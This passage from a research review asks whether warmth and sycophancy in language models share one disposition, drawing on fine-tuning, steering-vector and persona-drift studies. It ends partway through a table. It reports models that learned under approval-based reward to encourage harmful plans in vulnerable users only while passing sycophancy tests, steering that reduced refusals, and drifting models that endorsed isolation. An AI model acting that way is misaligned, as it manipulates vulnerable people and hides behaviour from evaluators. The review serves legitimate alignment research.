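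If warmth training strengthens a general tendency to go along with people, it should also make models help with more harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions, and found almost no change in refusal rates. GPT-4o refused 98.7% of the instructions before warmth training and 98.5% after it. Llama-70B changed most, from 95.4% to 93.5%, and two of the models refused slightly more often after training. This counts against a single disposition, at least one broad enough to cover both agreeing with mistaken beliefs and helping with harmful requests.

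The result depends partly on the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues included conversations in which ChatGPT had refused a request, so that the models would keep refusing after training, and GPT-4o rewrote those refusals warmly along with everything else. The experiment shows that a developer can make a model warmer without losing refusals, but it doesn't show what would happen if the warm examples contained no refusals.

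Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report a less reassuring result. They applied the same rewriting instructions to conversations from the same public collection and trained four small models on the rewritten versions. They did the same with 1,000 examples from a collection of mental health conversations, then gave each model 300 harmful instructions. With either kind of training data, compliance rose in two models and fell in two. This result is weaker than the claim in their abstract that warmth training makes models more susceptible to such requests.

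| Model | General conversations: before | After warmth training | Mental health conversations: before | After warmth training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 39.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 51.0% | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 95.3% | 60.7% |

SmolLM3 became more compliant after training on one kind of warm data and less compliant after training on the other, and Mistral did the reverse, so these results don't show a consistent effect of warmth. The scoring may also have understated the warm models' compliance. It counted a reply as non-compliant if it contained any of about 30 refusal phrases, including "I'm sorry", which a warm model might write out of sympathy before doing what the user asked.

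Cheung and Yang suspected that the problem arose because the assistant in ordinary conversations is usually warm while doing what the user wants, so a model has little chance to learn that it can be warm without complying. To make a second training set, they had GPT-4o rewrite conversations from the general collection so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the assistant was warm and calming. All four models trained on this set scored as warmer than before training. They also complied with fewer of the 300 instructions than the models trained on the plain warm replies, for example 27.7% against 56.3% in Llama. On a separate set of 265 prompts that used various tricks to get harmful answers, three models complied less and Qwen complied more.

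This looks like good evidence for separate tendencies, since training on different examples produced models that were still warm but less compliant. But the rewriting instructions also told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when necessary and to avoid agreeing with unsafe framings, so some of the improvement may come from them.

In the same experiment, Cheung and Yang also trained a version with the blunt users but the assistant's original replies. Compared with that version, making the replies warm and calming raised compliance with the 300 instructions by 5 to 24 points in three of the four models and lowered it in Mistral. There was no consistent difference on the 265 trickier prompts. So warmth may still have increased harmful compliance in some models, despite instructions meant to prevent this.

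### Closeness and personal advice

The single-disposition hypothesis also implies that a model should go along more with people who feel close to it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by including remarks such as "You know the real me" in some user messages. The remarks did not significantly change the effect of warmth training, which added 6.92 points to the error rate when the user expressed closeness and 7.43 when there was no remark.

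The user stated no belief in that comparison, so a loyal friend would have had little to go along with. When the user expressed closeness along with a false belief, the preprint's figures show that warmth training added an average of 11.1 points to the error rate across the five models, compared with 8.6 for a false belief alone. The increase was larger in every model. But pairing the false belief with a cheerful remark had a similar effect, with an average increase of 10.0 points. These simple averages, reported without a significance test, suggest that closeness had no special effect on the warm models.

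The models in this experiment also had no rapport with the user. They received one affectionate sentence claiming closeness from someone they had never talked to, while Dana's assistant would have two months of conversation to draw on, including her confidences and its own earlier replies. The result makes it less likely that affectionate words alone trigger agreement, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a long relationship.

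Plans like Dana's are also very different from factual questions such as what the capital of France is. Ibrahim and colleagues' main measurements all concern questions with clear answers, but they also ran a supplementary test on personal advice. In that test, warm models affirmed users more often in scenarios where they shouldn't have. This result, which they present as preliminary, favours the single-disposition hypothesis, and the test is the closest their study comes to a self-destructive framing. They suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might weaken the link.

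### Agreeable characters

A researcher can ask a model to play a kinder or harsher character instead of retraining it. For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 short character descriptions and gave them to 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. One character was a therapist for victims of domestic abuse, and another was an investor who buys struggling factories and strips their assets.

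To measure how agreeable each character was, the researchers had the model fill in a personality questionnaire on the character's behalf. The 40 items covered trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. The model then replied, in character, to 4,950 messages that stated an opinion and asked for agreement, such as a claim that schools should abolish grades. Each reply had to begin by agreeing (scored 1), partly agreeing or partly disagreeing (0.5), or disagreeing (0).

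In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed more with the user. The correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Shah and colleagues also split the characters into a more agreeable and a less agreeable half and measured the difference between them in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The abstract gives a maximum of 2.33, for SmolLM3 3B, but the results table gives 0.46 for that model. The largest value in the table is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B.

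A large d can describe a small change in behaviour if the characters differ little from each other. In OLMo, the more agreeable half had an average agreement score of 0.09 and the less agreeable half 0.03. In Mistral 7B, where the gap was widest, the scores were 0.33 and 0.25.

The other four models didn't show the expected relationship. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with practically everything, whatever the character. In Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B, the correlation was weakly negative. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, it was −0.48, with kinder characters agreeing slightly less. Shah and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less prone to the association, but one model of that size isn't enough to establish this.

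Part of the correlation may be built into the questionnaire. Its cooperation items measure a preference for avoiding conflict, and a character who avoids conflict will agree with people almost by definition. A character's own views can also affect whether it agrees. One message claimed that people who discuss their mental health at work only want attention. A trauma therapist would presumably disagree and an investor might agree, because of their views rather than any kindness or wish to please. The forced format also excludes how warmly a reply is worded, because the score depends only on whether the reply agrees.

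The comparison with the default assistant is harder to reconcile with the idea that a warm character must be a compliant one. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.36 with no character to play. Its average across the characters was 0.05, and even the more agreeable half averaged only 0.09. In all nine models where agreeableness predicted agreement, the more agreeable half of the characters agreed less, on average, than the default assistant. Perhaps a definite character gives a model a point of view to set against the user's opinion, which the default assistant mostly lacks.

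In nine models, most of these characters agreed with users less than the default did, which suggests that leaving the Assistant character isn't enough to make models go along with users. Persona drift could still explain what happens in long, intimate conversations, because the researchers assigned the characters instead of letting them develop. A companion that emerges gradually from Dana's conversations could be much more devoted to her than a therapist from a list.

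### Rewarding a user's approval

None of these experiments trained a model on the kind of reward that might produce harmful compliance. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and some of the conversations were about self-destructive plans.

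The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. In each round, it talked to the simulated users, another language model rated its replies as those users would, and the researchers trained Llama to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones. In one of the four settings, called therapy-talk, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it.

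Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage users to take drugs, steal or be violent, and sometimes gave advice on how to do these things. In another setting, where users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training.

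The researchers had designed these users to give good advice bad ratings. To make the setting more realistic, Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. The vulnerable users had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans while still giving the rest appropriate advice. The model could do this even without being told explicitly that a user was gullible.

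Shapira and colleagues argue that training should strengthen whatever wins approval, and here it did so separately for each kind of user. A model trained this way would encourage Dana if her messages suggested that she depended on it, but might challenge a more self-reliant user with the same plan, so it has no uniform tendency to please by agreeing. These therapy-talk conversations consisted of a single reply, so the background description was enough to produce the difference without months of rapport.

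Although the model behaved harmfully only with some users, the behaviour carried over to other kinds of harmful plan within the same setting, and often to other settings. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model being trained still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, apparently by generalising from borderline replies that had passed the filter. If rewarding mild approval can produce strong approval, a developer may get a dangerous result without rewarding anything obviously dangerous. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

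When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues think training had distorted this reasoning to fit the replies that earned reward. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, so these appeals may not show that misguided care led to the harmful replies.

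The study didn't measure warmth. Encouraging replies probably sounded kinder than warnings, but the reward depended on whether the simulated user liked the reply, and a reply in a cool tone could also have won approval. The results therefore show that rewarding approval can produce harmful compliance, but not whether the models also became warmer.

Experiments by Williams and colleagues show that harmful compliance can grow without a matching rise in ordinary sycophancy. They gave the trained models two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, and the scores often didn't change, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of the therapy-talk users had done so, the scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. A developer who relied on such tests could release a model that corrects false beliefs as well as the original did but still encourages someone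 like Dana to cut off her friends.

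## Whether warmth and agreement share a mechanism inside the model

If warmth training makes a model agree more, it may have strengthened one internal process that produces both warmth and agreement, or a separate process for each. Counting warm and agreeing replies can't distinguish these cases, but researchers can also examine the model's activations and alter them while it writes.

### Finding a direction and steering with it

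A model's activations pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each of which adds something to the list of numbers for every word or part of a word. To find the direction for a behaviour, researchers collect examples with and without the behaviour, record the list h at one layer for each example, and subtract one average from the other:

w = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it)

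Suppose the lists had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) for replies that agree and (1, 1) for replies that disagree. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0), the direction for agreement. To compare two directions, researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In lists of thousands of numbers, two directions picked at random nearly always have a cosine close to 0.

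Steering adds some multiple of the direction while the model writes:

h′ = h + αw

A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less. If that happens, and random directions of the same size do not have this effect, the direction influences the behaviour. This is stronger evidence than showing that the direction sorts the examples correctly, because a model can carry information that never affects its replies.

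Steering results can still be hard to interpret. The direction contains everything that differed on average between the two sets of examples, so if the warm examples were also longer, a "warmth" direction will partly be a length direction. A large steering strength α can also disrupt the model so badly that it writes nonsense.

A direction that can produce a behaviour also need not be its usual cause. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had the open model Gemma 2 9B play a character who agrees with people out of warmth and a wish for harmony. They extracted a few directions from these runs and added them to a neutral run, which reproduced 86% of the change in behaviour. But removing such directions while the model played the character had less than 7% of the effect of blanking out the whole layer. The model evidently had other ways to produce the same replies.

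### Emotion directions and sycophancy in Claude

The best evidence for a link comes from Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted "emotion vectors", which are directions in the model's activations, for 171 emotion words. For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

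In tests of sycophancy, the "loving" vector was most active during the most accommodating parts of Claude's replies. In one test, a user believed a dead grandfather was making the lights flicker to communicate. The vector was strongly active while Claude wrote that the user had found comfort in a meaningful pattern, and less active once Claude began explaining that brains are good at finding patterns.

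Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model. Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector made replies more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made replies less sycophantic but harsher, with more needless criticism or negativity.

In one test message, a user believed their paintings predicted the future and had become afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude attributed the apparent predictions to coincidence and selective memory. It suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness to see whether the prediction came true. It also told the user that the fear was real and that talking to someone about the anxiety might help.

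The researchers then added the "loving" vector at a strength of 0.1, or one-tenth the typical size of the activations at that layer. Claude called the paintings "a profound gift", told the user not to fear it, and suggested painting scenes of joy and healing. When the researchers subtracted the same amount, Claude gave a blunter version of its original reply, saying the claim should be "trivial to prove" and no longer mentioning the user's fear. When they subtracted the "calm" vector instead, Claude swore, told the user they were having a mental breakdown, and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

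This case is much closer to Dana's situation than a question about the capital of France is. The result roughly matches the single-disposition hypothesis, since steering Claude towards affection turned its challenge into an endorsement, and steering it away made its reply less kind. But Claude's unsteered reply was both kind and challenging, so the model can do both at its normal settings.

Affection also may not be what causes the effect, since "happy" and "calm" had the same effect. The "loving" vector may partly represent accommodation, because it comes from stories, where loving characters probably rarely contradict people.

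*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two simpler dimensions underneath such emotion vectors in one Llama and two Qwen models: how pleasant an emotion is (valence) and how agitated it is (arousal). Arousal affected agreement more consistently than valence did. On questions about politics, Llama 3.1 8B chose the answer that matched the user's stated views 78% of the time. This rose to 84% when the researchers raised arousal and fell to 61% when they lowered it. Shifting the model along random directions had almost no effect.

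That result is hard to reconcile with the Claude result, where adding calm, a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. Pleasantness may matter more in Claude, since love, happiness and calm are all pleasant. In Llama, making the emotion less pleasant cut agreement on the political questions to 47%, but on questions about language research, making it either more or less pleasant reduced agreement. The tests were also very different, since Llama picked from printed options while Claude wrote full replies.

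Raising arousal also made Llama refuse fewer harmful requests, and on one test its refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 59.5%. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because words that typically begin a refusal, such as "can't", lie in a different part of the emotional plane from words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Here". On this account, a push along an emotional axis changes which words the model is likely to write, and the rest of the reply follows from them. When they froze the scores of 21 such words as the model wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing the scores of 21 random words changed nothing.

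They tested this explanation only on refusals. If it also holds for agreement, a warm tone could lead to an endorsement simply because warm replies and agreeing replies often begin with the same words. Training the model on replies that open warmly and then disagree might break that link.

### A franker answer to an isolated user

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its pretrained version, measuring the emotion vectors just before each reply began. Post-training had increased the activity of subdued emotions such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced that of expressive ones, both pleasant ("playful", "enthusiastic") and unpleasant ("spiteful"). The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally difficult questions.

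One of the difficult messages could almost have come from Dana. The user had stopped talking to most people, felt that only the AI really listened, and asked it not to suggest spending less time together. The pretrained model's reply expressed some concern, but it also said the model was "honored" by the user's trust and offered to maintain "our special connection". The finished model wrote that cutting off family and friends was a warning sign it couldn't ignore.

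The model's replies became franker after training, whereas training that rewards a single disposition to please should have made them more flattering. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions, so strong activity in them can accompany a frank reply as well as a flattering one. The rest of the shift fits the steering results, since happier emotions became less active as the replies became franker. The comparison doesn't show which part of Anthropic's training was responsible, and a company that trained less deliberately against flattery might get a different result.

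The emotion vectors seem to come mostly from pretraining, because their pattern of activity was broadly similar in the two versions. Any link between affection and accommodation may therefore come from human writing, and later training may strengthen or weaken it. Yang and colleagues extracted a sycophancy direction from each of their three open models and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. A high score suggests that a dataset strengthened sycophancy but doesn't prove it.

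### Separate directions for agreement and praise

The main evidence against a single tendency to please comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found distinct directions for repeating a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), repeating a true one (genuine agreement) and flattering the user (praise). They drew their questions from simple arithmetic and eight sets of basic facts. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so a wrong answer indicated deference rather than ignorance.

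In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, reached a cosine of about 0.07 by layer 25, and moved somewhat closer again from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. The same pattern appeared in four other models.

They then steered along each direction in turn. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, for the behaviour they targeted and for whichever of the other two changed more.

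| Model | Behaviour targeted | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
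| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Flattering people and agreeing with their mistakes are both ways to please them. If one general tendency produced both, an intervention that made the model repeat more false claims should also have made it more flattering, but it barely did. The separation between agreeing with correct claims and agreeing with false ones is more surprising, because the replies can look identical. A model that repeats a user's answer of "5" writes the same thing whether the user is right or wrong, yet its activations differ. Sycophantic agreement is therefore unlikely to be just a general tendency to agree that has become too strong.

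The separation also held on harder material, though less cleanly. On questions about common misconceptions, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed any other. In conversations where users kept pressing a false assumption, the same steering made the model give in only about a quarter of a turn earlier. Steering towards genuine agreement had almost no effect on when the model gave in.

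None of this evidence involves anything close to a user in distress. The whole analysis depends on distinguishing sycophantic from genuine agreement, and that distinction is hard even to define for Dana's plan, which has no known correct answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues also left out emotional validation, which is probably the behaviour that best connects comforting Dana with endorsing her plan.

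The separation of praise and deference in arithmetic may be especially weak evidence about personal conversations, because models behave so differently in the two settings. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of replies about moral questions and 1.3% of replies about economics problems. Praise and deference can occur together far more often when people talk about their lives.

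### What a sycophancy direction contains

Labels can also make a direction look more specific than it is. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether a standard sycophancy direction captures deference to the user or just agreement. Buchan presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is deferring to the user, while one that agrees only that the Earth is round has its own position. The model deferred on seven topics, agreeing 93% of the time with whichever side the user took.

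Buchan calculated the direction from agreement to disagreement and added it while the model wrote. Agreement on the seven sycophantic topics fell by 89%. Agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14%, so the direction partly pushed the model to disagree in general.

The two kinds of agreement nevertheless occupied distinct regions of the model's activations, as Vennemeyer and colleagues would expect. Buchan's direction overlapped equally with both regions, probably because of the choice of examples. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement, whereas Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, so the resulting direction couldn't separate the two kinds. Buchan considers other explanations, including that the distinction sits in individual components of a layer and is lost when their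 outputs are added together.

The sycophancy in this experiment also depended heavily on the prompt. The original prompt told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation and should give its genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis. Agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% under that prompt to 5% under a neutral one and 2% under one that described the model as an expert. Because the original prompt also discouraged balance, the friendly role may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also counted agreement that is unlikely to harm anyone, such as telling a user that cats are better than dogs.

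Persona vectors have a similar problem. These are directions for character traits, and researchers usually find them by contrasting text that expresses a trait with text that expresses its opposite. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) illustrates sycophancy with a man called Alex, whose words are "a warm, empty echo" of other people's thoughts. His honest counterpart gives truthful, careful feedback and doesn't need approval. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines sycophancy as an emphasis on praise and agreement, two behaviours that Vennemeyer and colleagues found to be separate. If a sycophancy vector made from such descriptions overlaps with warmth, the overlap may come from how the researchers described the trait.

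Some overlap between traits is normal. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, and steering towards nervousness changed carelessness 18% as much as it changed nervousness, but few people would call the two a single trait. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports overlap between agreeableness and openness, and found that steering became much weaker when the researchers removed all overlap between the personality directions. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that persona vectors may also be entangled with refusing harmful requests.

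Warmth may not be a single direction either. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) uses separate vectors for three parts of empathy: reacting with emotion, showing understanding of someone's feelings, and asking about their experience. So a model could become much better at asking Dana about her friends without becoming more likely to approve of her leaving them.

### A shared influence on separate behaviours

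Sofroniew and colleagues found a steering vector that changes both tone and agreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues found vectors that each change only one form of sycophancy. These results could both be true of the same model. Suppose agreement lies along the direction (1, 0) and a caring tone along (0, 1). These directions are at right angles, so steering along one doesn't change the other. If the "loving" vector is (1, 1), it has a cosine of 0.71 with both, and steering with it makes the model more agreeable and more caring.

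Steering along one direction can change the behaviour associated with another even when the two don't overlap, because later layers transform whatever they receive. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), researchers steered two models with vectors for general roles, which were not designed to affect sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) summarises a result of this kind, in which vectors for doubtful or scrutinising characters achieved 68–98% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built vector did, although they were largely independent of the sycophancy direction.

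Jain and colleagues found that three kinds of sycophancy partly share a mechanism in one model. They had Gemma play a character who agrees out of warmth, one who flatters people to win approval, and one who gives in to avoid conflict. A classifier given only the text of the replies identified the character 57.8% of the time, but the three were perfectly separable in the model's activations from layer 14 onward. They still shared a dominant sycophancy direction and relied on mostly the same attention heads, the components that move information between words. Of the 96 heads the researchers examined, 26 mattered more for the warm character than for the other two, but removing the most important of these together had less than 5% of the effect of disabling the layer.

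The three characters may share this direction partly because the researchers built them all around the same trait, a willingness to accommodate others. The separation could also reflect the different instructions, although it largely persisted when the researchers replaced the characters with situations that put different kinds of social pressure on the model.

Both simple accounts are therefore too strong. Vennemeyer and colleagues changed the behaviours one at a time, which shouldn't be possible with a single disposition. But if the tendencies were fully separate, steering towards affection shouldn't have turned Claude's doubt about prophetic paintings into encouragement. Separate behaviours under a partly shared influence would explain both results, though nobody has yet measured both in the same model.

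### Steering warmth and sycophancy together

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested warmth and sycophancy directly against each other. To find a warmth direction free of agreement, they had language models answer 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, from very cold to very warm, while keeping the facts, advice and degree of agreement the same. An automated review found 503 prompts where the answer should contradict the user, and no reply to these endorsed the user's belief at any level of warmth. They were less successful at keeping length equal, so the direction may partly reflect length.

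They took a sycophancy direction from an older set of multiple-choice questions in which users state their opinions, and used it to steer Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The table shows how often the model preferred the sycophantic answer to the alternative, and how often it preferred the very warm reply to the very cold one.

| Steering | Preferred the sycophantic answer | Preferred the very warm reply |
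|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| The same, after separating the directions | 51.5% | 42.0–43.0% |

Steering away from sycophancy made the model much colder, as the single-disposition hypothesis predicts. The researchers then removed the overlap between the sycophancy and warmth directions and steered along both again. This recovered some of the warmth without increasing sycophancy, so the overlap explained part of the loss. The model was still much colder than it was originally.

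Steering towards warmth, by contrast, left sycophancy unchanged. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because warmth rose by just 4.5 points and sycophancy was already high, at 85%. Steering towards coldness would be a better test, because sycophancy could fall much further than it could rise.

The uneven result may come from the sycophancy direction itself. If it is partly a general direction for agreement, as in Buchan's experiment, subtracting it makes the model more likely to disagree in general. People often sound cold when they disagree in writing, and a model that had learned this pattern would lose warmth as it disagreed more, even if warmth had not been causing it to agree.

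## Tests with simulated users and long conversations

The single-disposition hypothesis predicts that compliance grows with rapport. Dana's two months of friendly talk build trust, but they also give the assistant a very long text to process, most of it about feelings, and perhaps stored notes about Dana. To separate these influences, researchers write the user's side of a conversation themselves, have another model write it, or replay an old conversation to a new model.

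### Drift in therapy-like conversations

Lu and colleagues followed three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, through simulated conversations. They first needed a measure of how close a model is to its trained character. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had it answer 240 questions under five versions of each instruction, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A second model checked which replies were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those. They did the same for replies in which the model simply behaved as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

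Assistant Axis = (average as the default Assistant) − (average across the roles)

The further a reply's activations lie along this direction, the more the model resembles the Assistant. Evaluators and consultants lie near the Assistant end, while ghosts, bards and hermits lie far from it. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without marking any role as the Assistant. In all three models, this second direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant direction at the middle layer, so resemblance to the Assistant seems to be the main way characters differ inside these models.

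Another model then played the user in 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Each area had five invented users with 20 topics each, and conversations ran for up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code and prose, but moved well away from it when users worked through emotional problems or questioned them about their own awareness. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user. Every area had the same 15-turn limit, so length alone can't explain the difference.

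In some conversations, the drifting models gave replies that would worry Dana's friends. One user was afraid to tell anyone but Qwen about a traumatic experience. Qwen offered to always listen "without judgment", and when the user considered going off-grid, it promised to "walk with you there". When the user said they would never talk to anyone else, it answered "I will be with you forever" and didn't suggest seeking other company. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. Llama told a user who had grown attached to it that it had never met anyone like them, and later endorsed their wish to leave the world behind.

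Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages while holding the models' activations within the Assistant's usual range. The models still offered support but now suggested contact with other people. These are a few chosen cases, so they can't show how often drift leads to harm.

A larger test did find a link between the two. The models first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then a harmful one, such as a request for help with a crime. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

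### Warmth away from the Assistant

These results fit poorly with the single-disposition hypothesis, because the Assistant end of the axis is the friendly one. When Lu and colleagues steered two pretrained models towards it, the models increasingly said they worked as therapists or consultants and described themselves as friendly, kind and helpful. If friendliness caused the compliance, holding a model near that end should have made it more willing to endorse isolation, but it made the model less willing.

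However, most people would find "I will be with you forever" warmer than a suggestion to ring a friend. The axis doesn't measure warmth, which may have a separate dimension. In Qwen, the third most important difference between roles ran from caregivers, counsellors and empaths to hackers, spies and robots. Lu and colleagues tentatively interpreted this as a range from empathetic to blunt. A model could therefore leave the Assistant character and stay just as warm, or become warmer.

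The researchers tracked only the Assistant Axis through the conversations, so it isn't clear whether Qwen also moved towards the caregiver characters as it drifted. If it did, warmth and compliance rose together, and the friendliness of the trained character differs from the devotion of the character that replaced it. Both characters are warm, but only the devoted one is likely to be pleased that Dana has no other friends.

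### How much the latest message explains

Most of the drift in emotional conversations may come from the user's latest message rather than from a growing bond. Lu and colleagues used numerical representations of the meaning of about 15,000 user messages to predict where a model's next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis. The latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position (R²), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models' positions seem to have depended mostly on the message they were answering, rather than shifting a little further with every turn.

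When users disclosed emotional vulnerability or demanded that the model reflect on its own nature, it tended to move far from the Assistant end. When they made practical requests, it tended to stay close to that end. In one conversation, Qwen drifted far from the Assistant end after a user told it to play an information broker involved in insider trading. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen returned to its normal range and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

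This evidence suggests that Dana's message would move the model nearly as far if it came from a stranger, which only weakly supports the idea that a bond builds up over the conversation. It doesn't rule out such a bond, because a stranger is unlikely to write that only the assistant understands her. The relationship has already shaped Dana's message, so an analysis that starts from the message will attribute the relationship's effect to the message. Earlier turns could also account for some of the 23% to 47% of the variation that remains unexplained. A cleaner test would keep the message the same and change the conversation before it.

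### The same message after different histories

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran such a test on 14 models with 3,298 messages. In each message, an invented user made a claim designed to get the model to agree. The researchers sent each message on its own, and again after a one-paragraph profile of the user, the user's conversation history of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or both. They counted inappropriate agreement, as they had in the preference data.

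| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| Long technical conversation | −1.45 |
| Long personal conversation | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then matching personal conversation | +3.53 |

Tens of thousands of tokens about mathematics, science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so length alone didn't make the models more agreeable. Conversations with personal content increased inappropriate agreement, and it was about 3 to 4 points higher than after technical conversations of the same length. This happened even when the personal conversation was someone else's, so the models weren't relying only on what they knew about the user. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing an effect of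 rapport, but the effect is small, and the researchers supplied the conversations, so the models hadn't taken part in them.

The profile had a much larger effect. A paragraph of facts suggests what the person believes and would like to hear, but it doesn't create closeness. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the profile apparently had to fit the claim. If Dana's assistant has stored a note that her friends exhaust her and that she values peace, the assistant might approve of her plan more because of that note than because of their two months of conversation. The profile's effect shrank when the researchers put a long conversation between the profile and the message.

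Agreement rose in every model after a matching profile, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The user's attitude in the message also mattered. With no history, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. A model that avoids friction would show this gap even with a stranger. However, some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the grader considered the user's openness when judging whether agreement was appropriate.

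### Two weeks of real use

Simulated users may have tidier conversation histories than real ones. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's history. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly in all ten.

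The study used the scoring from ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy. In the original version, when the forum had condemned a user's behaviour, models affirmed it in 42% of cases. The standard is strict, since a reply counts as sycophantic only if it doesn't even hint that the user did something wrong. Each model answered with no history, with the student's conversation, or with a memory profile, which is a model-written summary of that conversation. The last two columns of the table give the change in percentage points.

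| Model | Sycophantic with no history | With the conversation | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
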